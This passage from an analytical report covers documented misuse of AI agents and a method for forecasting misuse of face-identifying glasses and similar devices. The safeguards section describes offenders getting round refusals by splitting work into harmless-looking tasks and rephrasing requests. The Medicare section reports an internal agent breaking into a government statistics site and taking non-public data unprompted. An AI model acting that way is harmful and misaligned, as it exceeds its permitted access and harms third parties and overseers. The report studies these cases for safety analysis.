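Most of the offenders still used AI mainly to prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used it to develop tools, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. By contrast, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations described. The findings can both be true because the 2026 report covers the most notable cases, which Anthropic says are not typical. A reader who saw only those cases would overestimate how independently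 most criminals' agents work.

The espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100, although the attackers used 30 known hacking techniques, no more than some low-risk offenders used. Unlike those offenders, they had an agent that linked the techniques into one operation and decided what to do next. A forecaster who listed only an agent's separate abilities would have missed much of this danger.

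### Surveillance, weapons and fraud

Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also describes surveillance. A Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to help monitor public opinion and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. In Mali, a customer used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. As the customer had requested, the system could produce a file on any phone number without first requiring a court order.

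The report also includes six cases of work related to conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used several Claude agents at once, in separate roles, to develop rocket guidance software. The group test-fired one rocket, and the test appears to have failed. OpenAI had taken the reasonable precaution of treating ChatGPT agent as a possible biological danger, but its forecast covered this sort of engineering much less.

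One of the Anthropic cases is a fraud involving a network of fake dating apps. OpenAI's threat reports also describe scams, but the scammers discussed earlier used ChatGPT mostly to write, translate and plan, which they could have done with an ordinary chatbot. These cases don't establish how much additional fraud agents cause.

Stalking and harassment by private individuals are harder still to assess. Anthropic's 2026 report does not include them among its seven areas of harm, which are hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the illicit copying of its models. A man who asks an agent to check his former partner's public posts every morning may look like any other customer. He also needs far less computing power than an espionage group, so investigators looking for large operations could easily miss him.

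### Which safeguards held?

Safeguards against openly malicious requests have worked fairly well. Anthropic reports that one Iranian offender made ten plainly harmful requests and that Claude refused nine. This is roughly what one would expect from OpenAI's refusal tests for Operator, though the two results come from different models and ten requests is a very small sample.

The safeguards were much less reliable when offenders disguised the purpose of their work. The same Iranian offender had more success after splitting the work into smaller tasks that each looked harmless. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a report on people the authorities wanted to control, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions. Tests limited to one harmful task at a time, or to a single conversation,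 cannot measure this weakness well.

Banning accounts stopped some operations but came too late to stop others, because an AI developer usually can't take back a working program once its agent has written it. The Malian system runs on its owner's computers with a different AI model, so Anthropic's ban ended the customer's access to Claude but not the surveillance. The group in Yemen had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

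Safeguards that rely on the user's attention are also changing. In 2025 Operator paused on email sites if the user stopped watching, and usually asked before sending a message or buying something. In 2026 Claude in Chrome began to approve actions automatically when a separate program classified them as safe, although customers can switch this off. The tests suggest that this program works well against known attacks. But people who judged browser agents safe in 2025 because a human would confirm each important step were not assessing a product that approves actions automatically.

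### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency before it entered the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. OpenAI found no evidence that it had viewed patients' records.

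Nobody had asked the agent to break in, and no third party is known to have redirected it. The case was therefore a malfunction, so even a perfect forecast of misuse would not have included it. The errors in Operator's launch tests, such as ordering the wrong food, were far less serious.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned about it nine days later. Such a break-in may look exactly like a criminal's to the website's owner, so counts of hacking by AI agents could mix misuse with malfunctions until the developer explains what happened.

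Other cases also came to light slowly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026). It rated two of them as critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The company did not confirm its agents' attack on a wiki until Reuters had published a story about it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

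### How good were the forecasts?

| Harm | Launch forecasts for browser agents | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a user's data by prompt injection | Named clearly by OpenAI and Anthropic | Shown to be possible; frequency unknown |
| Fraud and spam | Named by OpenAI, with a warning about volume | Documented, but no reliable total |
| Hacking and extortion | Covered only by general rules against illegal activity | Documented repeatedly, mostly with a coding agent |
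| State surveillance | Partly covered by privacy tests | Several documented programmes |
| Stalking and harassment by individuals | Partly covered by privacy tests and usage rules | Too little evidence to score |

The developers identified the kinds of harm well if general rules count as forecasts, but only moderately well if they do not. OpenAI rated Operator's hacking risk as low, but it would be unfair to count this heavily against the company, because the later cases involved Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was better suited to hacking. A fair test of Anthropic would use its predictions when it launched Claude Code, not what it wrote about its browser agent.

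The forecasts were weaker on who would misuse agents. OpenAI's example of a harmful request was an order for controlled chemicals to be delivered to a home address. Many of the documented offenders were organised criminals, contractors or state employees who used agents in place of staff for weeks. They were more interested in getting through a large amount of ordinary-looking work than in getting one forbidden answer.

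None of the system cards estimated how many people would misuse an agent or when. The rates of successful prompt injection are precise, but they measure only whether the safeguards work, so Willison's warning remains unresolved. Judging it would require knowing how many attacks customers' agents have faced, how many succeeded and what the victims lost.

As with OpenAI's threat reports, developers publish most of the evidence about their own agents and choose which cases to describe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation organisation METR, doesn't fully solve this problem because it relies mostly on public reports. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR says it can't rule out that companies failed to notice or report much more severe incidents. Anthropic's higher count may mean that its agents behave worse, or only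 that the company looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them.

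## What can a forecast for the next agent or wearable usefully say?

Launch critics have usually named the right kind of harm without estimating how much of it there would be. A forecaster can estimate the amount by breaking it into four terms:

$$\text{offenders} = \text{users} \times \text{share with a motive} \times \text{share of those who try} \times \text{share not stopped}$$

The result is the number of people who succeed in misusing the product over some period, usually a year. Multiplying it by the average number of victims per offender gives the number of victims.

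Sales of similar devices give a reasonable first estimate of the number of users. Crime surveys help estimate how many people have a motive, because the offences existed before the device. The share who will try to misuse the device is mostly a guess, since it depends on how much trouble the device saves an offender. The maker can partly measure what share the safeguards fail to stop by testing them before launch, but only against methods its testers think of.

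Records of earlier misuse are most useful for checking the product of the last three terms. For example, the rate of stalking reports per AirTag reflects how many owners had a motive, how many acted on it and how many succeeded. A forecaster whose guesses multiply to a hundred times that rate should be able to explain why.

### Glasses that name strangers

Suppose a large maker gives its camera glasses a feature that names the people a wearer looks at, as Meta planned to do with Name Tag. The forecast below covers worldwide use in the first 12 months after release. It counts wearers who identify a stranger in order to harass, stalk, threaten or defraud them.

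A forecaster first has to choose past products to compare with the new one. *RiskLens* originally matched products with past incidents using eight features, none of which described the people a product might harm. After a user study, it added 13 more, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. For forecasting misuse, these additions probably matter more than the technology. Glasses that identify strangers resemble a fitness watch as hardware, but an offender would use them more like a tracking tag or a hidden camera.

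Three earlier products are useful here:

- **AirTag.** The reports to Apple work out at 90 to 270 per million tags a year.
- **Camera phones in South Korea.** About 6,000 illegal filming cases a year among roughly 50 million people is 120 per million. About three-quarters of the suspects in 2022 were not acquaintances of the victim, which leaves about 90 per million.
- **Google Glass.** Documented misuse was close to zero, but so few people owned Glass that this says little about a popular product.

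Public face-search engines are closer in function than any of these, but good figures on their misuse are hard to find. Data from the first two products suggest 90 to 270 recorded cases per million users a year.

The number of users is easier to estimate. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, according to heise online's *Meta sold seven million smart glasses*, and UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* puts the total since October 2023 at about nine million. In January 2026, Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica were discussing capacity for 20 million pairs a year or more (Bloomberg's *Meta Seeks Doubling of Ray-Ban AI-Glasses Output on Demand* (2026)). But growth then seems to have slowed. By October, EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include its hearing glasses, was growing by 20% (EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica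 Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026)). A forecaster who had treated that capacity as a sales forecast would probably have expected far too many users.

If unit sales also grew by 20%, Meta will have sold about 17 million pairs by the end of 2026. If half are still in use and most of their owners switch the feature on, it will have about eight million users.

| Term | Central value | Could be wrong by a factor of | Basis |
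|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8 million | 1.5 | Sales, and a guess about active use |
| Share with a motive | 1% | 3 | Crime surveys, adjusted by guesswork |
| Share of those who try | 5% | 4 | Guess |
| Share not stopped | 50% | 2 | Guess until someone tests the safeguards |

The lawyers suing Apple cited estimates that 6 million to 13.5 million Americans are stalked each year. If each victim had a different stalker, stalkers would make up about 2% to 5% of adults. Many stalkers already know their victim's name and would gain nothing from the feature, so the table uses 1%.

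Multiplying the central values gives 2,000 offenders in the first year. If every guess were wrong in the same direction, the answer could be 36 times too high or too low. Errors that are independent of one another partly cancel out, and the combined factor is then

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2+(\ln 3)^2+(\ln 4)^2+(\ln 2)^2}\approx 7$$

so a reasonable range is about 300 to 14,000 offenders. That may look too wide to be useful, but it would still help a maker decide how many investigators to hire, and it excludes both "a handful of cases" and "millions".

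The comparison with past products gives 720 to 2,160 recorded cases for eight million users. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that 40% of stalking offences reach the police. If the same share of the 2,000 offences did, there would be 800 recorded cases, which is within that range. This agreement is weak support, because anyone choosing the 5% has the earlier rates in mind. The 40% is also probably too high, since a woman who hears a stranger use her name may never learn how he got it.

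### Five questions that someone can settle

A range is hard to score, so the forecaster should also write questions with clear answers. The probabilities here are illustrative. Questions 2 to 5 are void unless the answer to question 1 is yes.

| Question | Probability | Deadline | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will a maker that has sold at least a million pairs of camera glasses release a feature that names people outside the wearer's contacts? | 30% | 31 December 2027 | The maker's release notes |
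| 2. Will prosecutors charge someone who used the feature to identify a stranger? | 60% | 12 months after release | Court documents that mention the feature |
| 3. Will eight large American police departments, chosen before release, hold at least 20 reports of such use in total? | 10% | 12 months after release | Public records requests |
| 4. Will someone find a working way to name people the feature is meant to leave out? | 85% | 6 months after release | Confirmation by a university or privacy regulator |
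| 5. Will fewer than half of bystanders in a daylight test notice that the glasses are identifying people? | 80% | 3 months after release | An outside laboratory's test, with its method published first |

The evidence on the first question is mixed. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Name Tag code Meta removed in June had been in the app since January and was on 50 million phones. A company that has already written and distributed the code could release the feature quickly.

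Past penalties give Meta a reason to hesitate. The digital rights group EFF lists settlements of $5 billion with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, $650 million with Illinois consumers in 2021 and $1.4 billion with Texas in 2024. The total overstates what face recognition alone has cost Meta, because confusing face-recognition settings were only one of many privacy complaints covered by the 2019 settlement. But dozens of state laws treat biometric data as sensitive and require consent to collect it, and a wearer can't get consent from everyone on a street. A maker could avoid some of this risk by having the device name only people who had agreed to it. That would still count as a release under Question 1, but there would probably be far fewer offenders.

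The second probability follows from the estimate of offenders. If prosecutors charge one in 2,000 within the year and mention the feature in court, the expected number of charges is 1. Treating charges as independent rare events, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

which the table rounds to 60%. The chance that a maker releases the feature and a charge then follows is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. A journalist who reported only the 60% would badly misrepresent the forecast.

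### If sales double or a safeguard fails

| Change | Offenders in the first year | Chance of at least one charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 63% |
| The number of users doubles | 4,000 | 86% |
| The safeguards stop nobody | 4,000 | 86% |
| The safeguards stop nobody and twice as many people try | 8,000 | 98% |
| All of these together | 16,000 | Over 99% |

Doubling sales doubles the number of offenders only if new buyers are as likely to offend as earlier ones. A cheaper model might attract more people who want the glasses for a single purpose, which for some could be a harmful one.

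The estimate already assumes that half of the offenders get past the safeguards, so a complete failure of the safeguards can at most double the result directly. It could have a larger effect by encouraging people who otherwise wouldn't have tried. For example, once someone sells a modification that disables the recording light, the buyer needs no technical skill. When a safeguard fails, a forecaster should therefore also raise the share of people who try.

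### A pendant that always listens

An always-listening pendant records conversations and turns them into searchable text. It works under a coat, and people nearby can't tell from its position whether it is recording them. The likely offender therefore resembles someone who misuses smart home devices more than a man who films strangers. He may be a partner, flatmate or manager who hears the victim every day.

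The wearer can also be the victim. A husband could give his wife a pendant, set up the account himself and read the transcripts. The forecaster should count such cases separately, because a safeguard that warns bystanders doesn't protect a wearer who doesn't know that someone else can log in. Family court records would be a better source than police reports for checking these forecasts, because separating couples have a reason to submit recordings as evidence.

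### An agent with access to a person's accounts

For an agent that can open someone's email and bank account, the formula covers only the people who direct the agent to do harm. The forecaster needs a second estimate for outsiders who use prompt injection. Multiplying the number of users by the share with a motive would not help with that estimate, because the users are the potential victims.

The number of victims per offender also varies far more for agents than for glasses. Someone wearing glasses can follow one stranger at a time, but a fraudster with several agents can write to thousands of people. Ten such fraudsters could do more harm than a thousand jealous partners, so the forecaster should estimate the two groups separately, because an average would be misleading.

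### Why forecasts for agents expire sooner

An agent can change substantially after launch without the customer buying anything, as Claude in Chrome did when it began approving some actions automatically. Glasses also get updates, but their camera and light stay the same.

The underlying models are also improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would mean about tenfold growth in a year. The figure comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled human would need and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

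Even specialists find this hard to keep up with. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, Cotra called the forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, within the original range, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so the comparison is loose. An early surprise can be a good reason to revise a forecast even if the forecast later turns out to be right.

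The growth rate of METR's task lengths seems more reliable than the lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) stresses that it matters which tasks the measurement is meant to represent.

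Two other criticisms bear more directly on misuse. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work is much messier than a test. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Offenders' work is messy too, so a forecaster would do better to use the trend to decide when to look again than to double the expected misuse each time the task length doubles.

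Falling prices mainly affect the share of people who attempt misuse. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fraud that needs $130 of computing per victim today would need about $10 a year later, and many frauds that lose money now would become profitable.

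Open-weight models limit how long a developer's safeguards can stay effective. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A developer can ban an offender from its own agent, but within months the offender may be able to run a similar one that nobody monitors. Running one takes hardware or rented computing, which will stop some people. A forecaster should still put an expiry date on any estimate of the share of misuse that safeguards don't stop, and assume that share will rise.

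### When to make a new forecast

The forecaster should choose the events that require a revision before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away.

| Event | Term to estimate again |
|---|---|
| Three months pass for an agent, or 12 for a wearable | All |
| Sales are 50% above or below the forecast | Users |
| The computing cost of a likely misuse falls by half | Share who try |
| METR's measured task length doubles | Share who try, and victims per offender |
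| An update removes a confirmation step or names more people | Share who try, and share not stopped |
| Someone publishes a working way around a safeguard | Share who try, and share not stopped |
| An open-weight model matches the agent on a relevant test | Share not stopped |

The first forecast should stay on the record with its original score. Otherwise a maker could revise the forecast until it was right and then claim to have foreseen the misuse.

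### Making the forecast count

A maker can consult people and then ignore them, as Access Now says Facebook did. Consultation would have more effect if the maker had to write down which advice it rejected and why, and if the people consulted could read the explanation before launch. For glasses that identify strangers, the people consulted should include women whom men have filmed in public, people in hiding from a former partner, and blind people who would benefit from the glasses.

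The maker should also write down before the test what result would stop the launch, so that a manager can't decide afterwards that a worse result is good enough. Suppose the maker requires that at least 80% of bystanders notice the warning in daylight. If 80 out of 100 people noticed it in a test, that would not be enough, because the true rate could easily be 72%. About 88 would have to notice before the maker could be reasonably confident of meeting the standard.

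Makers also need to publish outcomes, so that nobody has to wait for a lawsuit to learn them, as happened with Apple's stalking reports. Every three months, a maker could publish its complaints per million active users along with the number it had predicted. Rivals could then use the figures as a base rate for their own products, which may be why no maker wants to go first. A regulator could solve this by requiring all makers to publish the same figures.

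### Objections to publishing

Published forecasts could teach offenders how to misuse a device. Publicity may have prompted some of the talk about misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that misuse followed. A forecaster can usually publish the kind of harm, its expected scale and a deadline while keeping the method private. For example, a forecaster could safely publish "someone will get past the limits on naming" but withhold the steps at least until the maker has fixed the flaw. In the rare cases where the idea itself is dangerous, a regulator could hold the forecast and release it later.

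Legal liability is the more serious objection for a company. A written forecast is evidence that the maker knew of a danger, and a victim's lawyer would certainly quote it. But not writing one protects the maker less than it seems to. In the AirTag case, the judge relied on common sense to find that stalking was foreseeable, and the lawsuit exposed Apple's internal documents anyway. A forecast mainly hurts a maker that predicted a harm and did little about it, which is arguably how liability should work.

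Lawyers could make every forecast as vague as the risk sections in companies' annual reports. To discourage this, lawmakers could prevent a published forecast from serving as the only proof of negligence if it included numbers and the maker ran the tests it had promised. Some victims would lose useful evidence, which may be acceptable if nobody would write the forecast down otherwise, but excluding forecasts from court altogether would go too far.

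The last objection is that forecasting delays useful products, which does harm some people. A blind person who could use the glasses to recognise friends across a room has to wait while the maker tests a warning for bystanders. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic, as many of those about Google Glass were. But forecasting now takes little time, because AI systems can estimate probabilities quickly, and a field test with 100 people might take a few weeks. Meanwhile, the maker could offer blind users a version that names only friends who have agreed to it. Delaying the general version by a month or two seems acceptable when people will wear the glasses for years.
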